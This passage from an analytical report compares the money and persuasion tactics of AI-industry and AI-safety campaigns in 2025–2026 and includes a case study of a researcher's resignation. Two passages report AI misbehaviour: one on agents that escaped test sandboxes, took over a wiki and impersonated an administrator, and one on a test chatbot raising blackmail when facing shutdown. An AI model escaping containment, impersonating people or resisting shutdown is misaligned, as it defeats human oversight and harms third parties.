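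The companies publish no comparable total for consumer advertising about AI, but OpenAI's minute-long advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl alone cost about $14 million, according to press reports. That is more than twice what the Future of Life Institute spent on outreach in all of that year.

| Organisation | Announced or planned | Raised | Spent or committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | Over $1bn in 2026 | | $351m in 2025 |
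| Future of Life Institute | | $45.4m in 2025 | $46.2m in 2025 |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | | $40m from Anthropic, plus undisclosed gifts | $20.8m on elections by July 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | | $11.7m by October 2026 | Included in the $48m |
| Leading the Future's super PACs | Over $140m, with affiliates | $80.8m by December 2026 | $37.6m on elections |
| Build American AI | $10m campaign | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
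| Innovation Council Action | $100m | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta's state committees | $65m | | |
| Four companies' federal lobbying | | | $50.9m in 2025 |

### Three ratios

A narrow comparison includes only outreach to the general public about AI. Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign, and the Future of Life Institute's audited figure for one year was $5.8 million, which gives industry a lead of 1.7 to 1. This ratio is rough because it compares a campaign with a year of spending and leaves out several smaller campaigns on the safety side.

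A middle definition adds election spending, most of which also reaches voters. This raises industry's total to $47.6 million and the safety side's to $53.8 million, so the safety side moves ahead of industry.

The broad definition, which critics of the safety movement tend to use, also counts all of the movement's philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives 2025 totals for six funders. These add up to about $540 million, including an estimated $400 million from Coefficient, though some of the grants overlap. Adding the rest of the Future of Life Institute's budget brings the safety side to about $635 million. Industry's total, including federal lobbying, is $98.5 million.

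| What counts | Industry | Safety | Industry to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: public outreach about AI | $10m | $5.8m | 1.7 to 1 |
| Middle: outreach and elections | $47.6m | $53.8m | 1 to 1.1 |
| Broad: outreach, elections, lobbying and all safety grants | $98.5m | About $635m | 1 to 6 |

The broad ratio is unfair to the safety side because it counts that side's research but not industry's. A critic who counts grants to study AI's dangers should also count the companies' budgets for building and selling AI. The largest technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment in 2025, and including that money would give industry a lead of hundreds to one. Neither ratio reveals much about persuasion.

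Even within the middle definition, the gap depends on whether one counts money raised or money spent. In July 2026, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed both figures for the two main super PAC networks on the same page. Leading the Future's network had raised $75.8 million and Public First's $9.2 million, a ratio of about 8 to 1. They had spent $24.7 million and $20.8 million, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Leading the Future was saving most of its money, while Public First's super PACs had spent more than twice what the tracker showed them raising, evidently with help from their parent nonprofit.

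The safety side seems to have spent more in the most expensive contest, the Democratic primary in which Bores was running. The two networks put $21.3 million into it, of which Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. That leaves about $13 million for Public First's side, although the New York Post put the pro-Bores effort by groups tied to Anthropic at $10 million. Spending shouldn't be mistaken for influence, however. Bores lost, and in November so did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

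The middle definition is the most useful for testing the claim that the two sides spend similar amounts, because it counts money aimed at the public and excludes research. On that definition, critics are about right for 2025 and 2026, though undisclosed money could change this. If Innovation Council Action and Meta spent all they planned to, industry would outspend safety advocates by about 4 to 1, not counting the tens of millions that Public First Action had in reserve.

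### Money that fits neither side

All these ratios use the earlier definition of an industry campaign, so they count Anthropic's political money on the safety side. Someone who counts any AI company as industry, whatever it says, could move Public First's $20.8 million to the industry side, assuming that Curi's $48 million includes it. The middle ratio would then be about 2 to 1 in industry's favour.

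Individual companies are divided as well. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to its rival, Leading the Future. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million but withdrew, which Curi attributes partly to a revolt inside OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, may become one of the largest funders of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026.

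Some safety donors have also held stakes in AI companies. Like Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn has donated to the Future of Life Institute and sits on its board, although the institute refuses money from all AI companies, including Anthropic. Much of the new money safety groups expect depends on the success of these companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, predicts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

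These interests don't all give donors a reason to promote alarm. A prohibition on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, so a donor who owns them and supports a prohibition is arguing against his own financial interest. The more plausible worry is that such donors will be too gentle with AI companies. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

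Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that talk of future catastrophe serves the industry. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by calling for more research, he writes, and AI companies delay it by flooding the debate with hypothetical risks. If he is right, some of the safety side's money should be counted on the industry's side. But not everyone in the industry acts as though safety advocates were helping it. OpenAI's president and the investors behind Leading the Future have paid tens of millions of dollars to a network that attacks AI safety advocates as "doomers".

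### Profit and conviction

Safety advocates often answer the parity claim by saying that their donors are trying to prevent a disaster, while the companies' donors are trying to make money. This difference is irrelevant to what moves opinion, because an advertisement has the same effect on a viewer whether a philanthropist or an investor paid for it.

Motive matters more when the public has to take someone's word for something. A company that will earn billions if regulators stay away has a reason to call its product safe whether or not it is. A donor with nothing to gain financially has less reason to invent a danger, so her warning deserves somewhat more trust. But conviction can distort judgement too. Someone who believes that humanity may die out could decide that exaggerating a little is justified if it helps prevent that.

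Critics say that Anthropic's motive is commercial. Sacks has accused it of "sophisticated" regulatory capture, which happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving firms within it. The rules usually do this by raising costs, since testing and reporting requirements need lawyers and engineers. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford them more easily than a start-up can. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

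Anthropic replies that every AI company needs more scrutiny, including Anthropic. A company seeking an advantage would say the same, so the design of the rules is better evidence. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law that Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares start-ups and weakens the simplest version of the capture argument, though a law could still favour one large company over another. A licensing scheme that applied to every developer would fit the capture argument much better.

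The argument fits the Statement on Superintelligence least well. A prohibition would stop Anthropic, like everyone else, from building superintelligence, so Anthropic couldn't gain market share in it. Anthropic might still benefit if the ban protected its existing models from better ones, but OpenAI and Google would benefit equally.

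## Comparing the two sides' tactics

The parity claim depends on the two sides' methods as well as their budgets, including whether either side hid its sponsors, used misleading content, faked support or suppressed the other side. Two campaigns with equal budgets would still differ if one told voters who was paying for its messages and the other hid it.

### Online creators

AI safety groups pay creators because creators have audiences the groups lack. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One collaboration it paid for got 1.6 million views. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, that got 1.8 million.

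The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to develop content about AI safety. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they published in that time dealt with AI's impact on society. The condition did not dictate their conclusions, and a video about workplace automation counted towards the 60% as much as one about extinction. Sponsorship also does not seem to have secured Green's agreement. He said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and wants his viewers to hear a variety of views.

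ControlAI and the institute both discuss these payments openly with reporters. Disclosure to viewers matters more, because few of them will read an interview with the sponsor, but the Inquirer does not report whether the Frame fellows told their viewers about the fellowship.

On the industry side, Build American AI pays lifestyle influencers to promote American AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relays a WIRED investigation, reports that the campaign encouraged them to talk about the risks China's progress could pose to American jobs, privacy and security.

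A larger operation came to light in November 2026, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their shortened links all passed through a tracking address belonging to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Most of the posts gave no sign of being paid for. One carried an advertising label naming Build American AI. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action.

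There is good evidence that somebody paid for these posts, but weaker evidence about who did. OpenAI's president helps fund Build American AI but is unlikely to have paid for the many articles that attacked OpenAI as "woke". Three of the articles were cautious about AI. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, is a critic of the industry. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Hiding payments to creators for political support is mostly legal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no federal rule requires creators to disclose these payments, and that some campaigns had asked creators to conceal them. Only California and Texas require creators to disclose payments from political campaigns, according to Fortune (2026). But an undisclosed payment is still hidden sponsorship, and most of the documented cases in AI are on the industry's side.

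### Issue advertisements

The Future of Life Institute put its name on its 2026 advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, from the start. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reported that the first five states were Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and that the budget was up to $8 million. One advertisement praises the hands that built America and includes the line "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work". Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, quotes another, in which the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents.

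These passages are about work and family and do not mention the institute's best-known demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute campaigns publicly for the prohibition under the same name, so it is hardly hiding its aim. A critic could still call this a bait-and-switch that counts voters worried about chatbots and jobs as supporters of something much larger. The institute would mislead people if it later cited support won by these advertisements as support for a prohibition.

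Build American AI's first advertisements, in November 2025, sounded surprisingly similar to safety advocates' messaging. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, summarised their message as a call for standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. A viewer could easily think the sponsor wanted stricter regulation. The industry wants those standards to be federal to avoid separate rules in each state. Public First Action accuses Leading the Future, Build American AI's parent network, of using talk of a federal standard to hide its opposition to any regulation. This is a rival's interpretation, but the advertisements do little to counter it.

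In September 2026 Build American AI began advertising the benefits of data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, but did not disclose the exact budget. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes one of the group's social media posts as saying "Data centers are not evil". The group defended the campaign by saying "the loudest and most extreme voices" should not dictate America's future. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) pointed out that this description of its opponents was wrong, because an August survey had found that 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area. The institute exaggerates too. When its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, launched Protect What's Human, he said the companies' technology was "designed not to help us, but to replace us", a sweeping claim about their motives.

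The two sides differ more clearly in what they disclose about their funding. Build American AI puts its own name on its posts, but Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted when the group launched that it does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future is known to fund it, and others may too. The institute's audited accounts name the related foundation that supplies nearly all its income.

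### Groups presented as grassroots

The most serious charge of astroturfing against the safety side concerns Humans First, which organises protests against AI companies. The Center for AI Safety created the group. Two people from the center incorporated it in California in January 2026, and the center gave it a start-up loan. Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan organisation with a left wing and a right wing. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) recounts that a month later the group announced it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new chair was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

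In Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel called the group a fake grassroots movement and complained that its website did not mention the effective altruists who founded it. He works for an organisation on the other side of the dispute, but his account of the group's origin is largely right.

Kremer told the Examiner that Dustin Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. Later reporting makes the separation look less complete. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found that members of the center had asked around for someone to lead the group's conservative half, and that a former Tea Party colleague had recommended Kremer. She acknowledged that the group had not repaid the center's loan and would not say how large it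 was. Humans First did not answer a question about other funders. Transformer, which covers AI policy, had no obvious reason to embarrass the group, because it gets most of its money from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, as the article disclosed.

The protesters themselves were real. Transformer's reporter joined more than 30 of them at a demonstration against a data center in New Jersey. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and those she interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Some had already opposed the project at council meetings. Logan Dobson, a political consultant, claimed that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated, but he was apparently wrong.

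Humans First is therefore more like the student group that, in Walker's account, for-profit colleges set up in 2010 than like a forged letter. A sponsor supplied the organisation, and sincere people used it. Humans First partly meets the hidden-sponsor criterion, because someone who reads "grassroots conservatives" would not guess that a San Francisco research nonprofit had founded the group. It does not meet the faked-support criterion. But the people in New Jersey were protesting against a data center, so a legislator could not tell from the protest whether they also opposed superintelligence.

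Build American AI is harder to assess on this point because the reporting on it describes advertising and paid creators, with very little about volunteers or local chapters. Its closest equivalent to a grassroots group may be the paid posts, since dozens of influencers sharing one article can look like independent enthusiasm. If Build American AI bought many of the undisclosed posts that Dowdell found, it simulated support more directly than Humans First did, but so far only the one labelled advertisement names Build American AI.

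### Election advertisements that leave out AI

Both super PAC networks spent money made in AI on advertisements that never mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that recommended a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First Action's super PACs likewise backed a Republican and a Democrat with advertisements that took opposite positions on Trump.

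The Leading the Future network runs the super PACs Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republicans, while the Public First Action network runs Jobs and Democracy for Democratic voters and Defending Our Values for Republicans. A viewer who saw one of these names at the end of an advertisement could not tell from it that the group had anything to do with AI. The groups can answer that their purpose is easy to look up. American Mission, for example, states on its website that it backs Republicans with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision". Public First Action has also announced some of its advertising as a reward for supporting AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

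One of the Republicans in that campaign was Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman. A Florida committee funded by Leading the Future had also supported his run for governor. Two networks that disagree about how to regulate AI were therefore promoting the same man, and his supporters could not have told from this what he would do about AI regulation.

Such advertisements may contain only true statements, but they conceal why the sponsor cares who wins. They can't have changed many people's views on superintelligence, since they don't discuss it. They would affect a buy-in test mainly if a legislature applied the test, because they help determine who is elected to it.

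The safety side is less open about its donors. Leading the Future's super PAC names everyone who gives to it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action collects money as a 501(c)(4) group and passes it to its super PACs, which hides the original donors. Public First Action had passed on about $24.3 million by November 2026, according to the filings Koltai examined. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, so if Public First Action respected that condition, the public does not know who supplied any of that money.

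Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue in AI policy. Leading the Future is not fully open either. Greg Brockman and his wife give in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the midterms.

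### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future is much less open about where its money goes. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed a complaint about Think Big and American Mission with the Federal Election Commission. Think Big had reported that 96.8% of its spending went to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported that 94.4% went to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies had registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website.

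American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, website services and bank fees. The watchdog argued that a new company with no public presence could hardly have done all that work and must have passed the money to other contractors. If the companies are only extensions of the super PACs, election law requires the super PACs to name those contractors. The complaint covered about $10.5 million. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to The Intercept's analysis.

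The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law. The complaint is an allegation, and the commission may not rule on it for years. When the news site NOTUS reported on a related complaint in May, the commission had gone more than a year without the four members it needs to open investigations or impose penalties. The watchdog, Campaign Legal Center, is at least not an ally of the safety groups. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it groups Anthropic with OpenAI among the companies spending money to buy political influence.

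The arrangement hides who did the work, but the donors' names remain public. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that political consultants may simply not want to be seen working for an unpopular industry, or for both parties at once. Even so, hiding contractors makes other concealment harder to detect. A viewer who suspects that someone paid an influencer usually has to search election filings for the payment. A payment made through Lantern or Summit Ridge would not appear there, though nobody has shown that either company paid influencers.

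### Journalists and congressional staff

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at established news outlets, grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 group's articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centers' energy use, and occasionally about AI's benefits. The Examiner did not compare them with other AI reporters, many of whom cover the same subjects, so its review can't show that the money changed the coverage.

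Tarbell's defence is an editorial firewall. Its director, Cillian Crosson, said that the fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell", and the center says it selects fellows for journalistic ability and knowledge of AI, "not ideological alignment". NBC News added a disclosure when its Tarbell fellow covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. Such a firewall can protect individual stories, but donors still decided that there should be more reporters on AI at a time when newsrooms were laying people off.

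The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which philanthropists pay for coverage of AI's risks, the coverage frightens people, and their fear gives safety organisations more power. It includes no measurement of whether the coverage frightens people. Tarbell names its donors, so readers can find out who sponsors the coverage, but they would not know to check if an article lacked a disclosure like NBC's.

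The Horizon Institute's fellows work for officials, so they are very unlikely to have produced public opposition. Horizon lists them on its website, including some awkward details, such as that one fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, another watchdog, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replied that it does not direct fellows to particular offices, and a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that senior aides supervise his. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both noted that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Horizon's director would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

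A better example of concealment in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* involves the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was not final, but a proposal that congressional staff have already seen is influencing policy even if it is unfinished. Lobbyists of every kind also circulate private drafts.

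Industry has no direct equivalent of either fellowship, though Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, thought Open Philanthropy was copying the network that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington. In the media, the pro-industry campaigns relied more on buying articles. Some of those that Urban Legend's influencers promoted were labeled "Sponsored", and others were unsigned editorials on Lyceum, a site that launched in June 2026. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter essay, describes an AI-written news site where more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy. An investigator traced the site to consultants connected with Leading the Future's network, but that doesn't show the network ordered it. If the account is right, the site is worse than anything alleged against Tarbell, whose fellows report to editors at newsrooms their readers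 know.

### Chatbots, platforms and subpoenas

AI companies also control products that safety groups can't match. People ask chatbots about AI, and a developer could quietly slant millions of answers, which would give it the advantage of a hidden sponsor. Google and Meta also own platforms where safety groups look for an audience, and they could suppress the other side by burying their critics' posts.

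AI companies could use their platforms and chatbots to sway public opinion, but that doesn't show that they do. Kremer has complained of censorship by companies like Meta, but the video about Anthropic's experiment drew 10 million views on YouTube, which Google owns. Outsiders could test for slanted answers by regularly asking several companies' chatbots the same policy questions.

The accusation about OpenAI's legal tactics comes closest to a charge of suppression in this dispute. For example, OpenAI served a subpoena on the investigator who traced the AI-written news site. A subpoena can be a proper request for evidence, but responding to one can also take a small nonprofit a lot of time and money. The critics have continued to speak out, so the public can still hear their side.

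### When message testing becomes manipulation

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre co-founded, promises on its website to run campaigns built on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". A critic of manufactured opinion would expect to find such wording. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) publicised poll results for a set of principles it was promoting, and led with the most popular, "Humanity must remain in control of AI", at 83%. On the industry side, Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, said that messages would work better if they stressed a revival of American manufacturing or tools that help consumers. He was describing a strategy, and there is no public information on how much testing was behind it.

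Testing messages becomes manipulation when campaigners keep a winning message that they have good reason to think misleads people. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, came close to this. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that his video about an Anthropic test, in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail, initially flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views. The new word was based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but someone who saw only the title could think that an AI had tried to kill a real person.

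Both sides appeal to fear. On the safety side, Spartz told other creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", while Build American AI's influencers warned their followers about China.

One practical check is whether a message would still work if the audience knew why the campaign had chosen it. The institute's advertisement about a hard day's work would probably still work. A Utah Democrat might well ignore the anti-MAGA advertisement after learning that AI investors had paid for it and for pro-MAGA ones in Texas.

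### The tactics against the criteria

| Tactic | Hidden sponsor | Misleading content | Faked support | Suppression | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online creators | Safety: unclear for Frame fellows. Industry: yes, in most posts found | Some on the safety side; industry unclear | Safety: no evidence. Industry: possible | No evidence | Industry worse |
| Issue advertisements | Safety: no. Industry: group named, donors not | Exaggeration on both sides | No | No | Similar content; industry discloses less |
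| Grassroots groups | Safety: partly. Industry: unknown | Safety: "grassroots" label omits the founder | Safety: no. Industry: unknown | No | Record too thin |
| Election advertisements | Safety: most donors hidden. Industry: donors named | Both omit their real interest | No | No | Same method; safety discloses less |
| Delaware companies | Contractors hidden, donors named | No | No | No | Industry only |
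| Journalism and congressional fellowships | Donors named or traceable, not always prominently | No evidence | No | No | Mainly safety |
| Bought articles and the AI-written site | Yes, in several cases | Yes, if readers take them for news | Possible | No | Industry only, on present evidence |
| Control of chatbots and platforms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possible but unproven | Industry only; record too thin |
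| Subpoenas to critics | No | No | No | Alleged | Industry only |
| Message testing | No | One borderline title on the safety side | No | No | Record too thin |

The best evidence that both sides use the same tactics comes from election advertising, where the two networks behaved almost identically and the safety side hid more of its donors. The claim is weakest for paid posts and articles, because most of the documented concealment there favoured industry. That difference may shrink if someone investigates the safety side as closely. Dowdell found the undisclosed posts by following one marketing firm's links, so he would have missed a safety group that hired a different firm.

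## A worked case: the September 2026 resignation and the charge of a coordinated campaign

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were endangering everyone. Reporters and bloggers looked closely at AI safety advocates afterward, and critics said that safety donors and publicists had orchestrated the alarm. A watchdog group then studied the critics' posts and accused the critics of orchestrating the backlash. Both accusations concern the same few weeks, which makes it easier to hold them to the same standard.

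### From the resignation to the calls for a slowdown

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and then for at most a few months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than this quotation suggests. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not make this decision alone, which is close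 to the idea behind the public buy-in test.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his posts had 173 million views by 25 September. The day after he resigned, somebody created a Wikipedia article about him, and he gave an interview to the television journalist Anderson Cooper. He was less alarming there than in his posts. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarised him as saying that people did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. He responded to the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's value by saying that he would not profit, because he had left before his shares vested (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*).

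Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

People in the industry had other reasons to worry that month. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three recent incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of restricted test environments and took unauthorised actions. In the latest, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They posed as one of its administrators by registering a username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI had apparently known for months, but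 the incident became public only a few days before Coxon resigned. Johnston also notes that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed finding ways to control the pace of development. The incidents and the July endorsement make it harder to attribute the alarm in September to publicists.

Within a week of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the responses in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed, but later explained that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would continue to be rapid. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a slowdown too. A slower pace is much milder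 than the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, so none of these men was endorsing the Statement's position.

### "Psyop" and "hoax"

David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that they linked it to the midterm elections and to growing competition from open-source AI. On X, Sacks then told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance similarly said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop before asking the government for regulation.

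The challenge is fair, since people who believe what Hubinger believes should be willing to give something up. But Sacks allowed only two explanations for a company that carries on, and Coxon had already given a third, that each company fears being overtaken. A company that won't stop alone may sincerely want a rule that stops everyone. Sacks partly anticipated this by telling the companies to agree among themselves, but an agreement would not bind anyone outside it, including Chinese developers.

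President Trump went further on 14 September. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and grouped fears of AI with the Russia investigation and climate change. The same day he told an audience of technology executives by speakerphone that the idea of an AI takeover was a "hoax". In the statements Basu quotes, he does not explain how Democrats would have recruited Anthropic's staff.

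A hoax is a claim that the people spreading it know to be false. Hubinger stated his fear under his own name, in terms that embarrassed his employer, and Coxon gave up shares in a company that was about to go public. Both may be badly wrong about AI, but there is little reason to think either is pretending.

The following week, a memo attacking effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also names his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband did once lead a philanthropy that funded AI safety. But much of the memo is about veganism, abortion, shrimp and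 rights for digital minds, none of which it directly ties to Amodei. He says he is not an effective altruist, and his sister told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from the movement, so these denials deserve some caution.

The critics also attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September the Foundation for Freedom Online objected to METR's collaboration with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, and to the METR chief executive's support for open borders. Only the first complaint has any bearing on whether METR is an independent evaluator.

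### Coxon's past

The most detailed case against Coxon came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI. Goertzel (2026) says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that he first took the story at face value. He then learned that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits' funding, took the figure from its reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip" because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public, but he is confident that the scholarship programme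 existed.

From this Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the companies to change them from inside and then deliberately timed his resignation. He points out that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies for that purpose. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

If the scholarship is genuine, it is decent evidence that Coxon worried about AI before he worked on it, but much weaker evidence of why he resigned when he did. He could have worried about AI in his early twenties, hoped that OpenAI or Anthropic would handle it responsibly, and decided after three years that they wouldn't. Goertzel offers no message, payment or witness from 2026 that supports his version over this one, and he himself hedges the claim about timing.

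His claim that the public heard an incomplete story is stronger. Many people presumably took Coxon for an ordinary engineer whose work had frightened him, and some would have given his warning less weight if they had known about the fellowship and the scholarship. That gives interviewers a good reason to ask about them. But a grant to a student four years earlier does not make the donor a sponsor of everything he says afterwards. Coxon has also been open about his plans, telling TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that publishes forecasts about advanced AI.

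### The publicists

Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of effective altruism, made a more serious charge on 24 September, that a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisations. Its sources identified the firm as DEY., which represents many prominent safety advocates. One source, said to have direct knowledge, added that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. This account comes from Pirate Wires' own summary, as reproduced in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a post on the conservative forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026).

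The summary gives no response to these claims from Coxon or DEY. Coxon had made his denial earlier, and he wrote in his original posts that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt".

Coxon's posts reached 100 million people in a day, so he would have had more interview requests than he could answer, and he might have accepted help on the second day. His denial could then have been true when he made it but no longer true a week later. The claim about Soares matters more, because it would mean that someone at the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but it rests on one unnamed person. Even if that person is right, it would still be unclear who first had the idea, who paid, or whether anyone helped write the posts. A dated contract or a few emails could settle most of this, and Coxon could help by saying when he first spoke to the firm.

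### The counter-accusation

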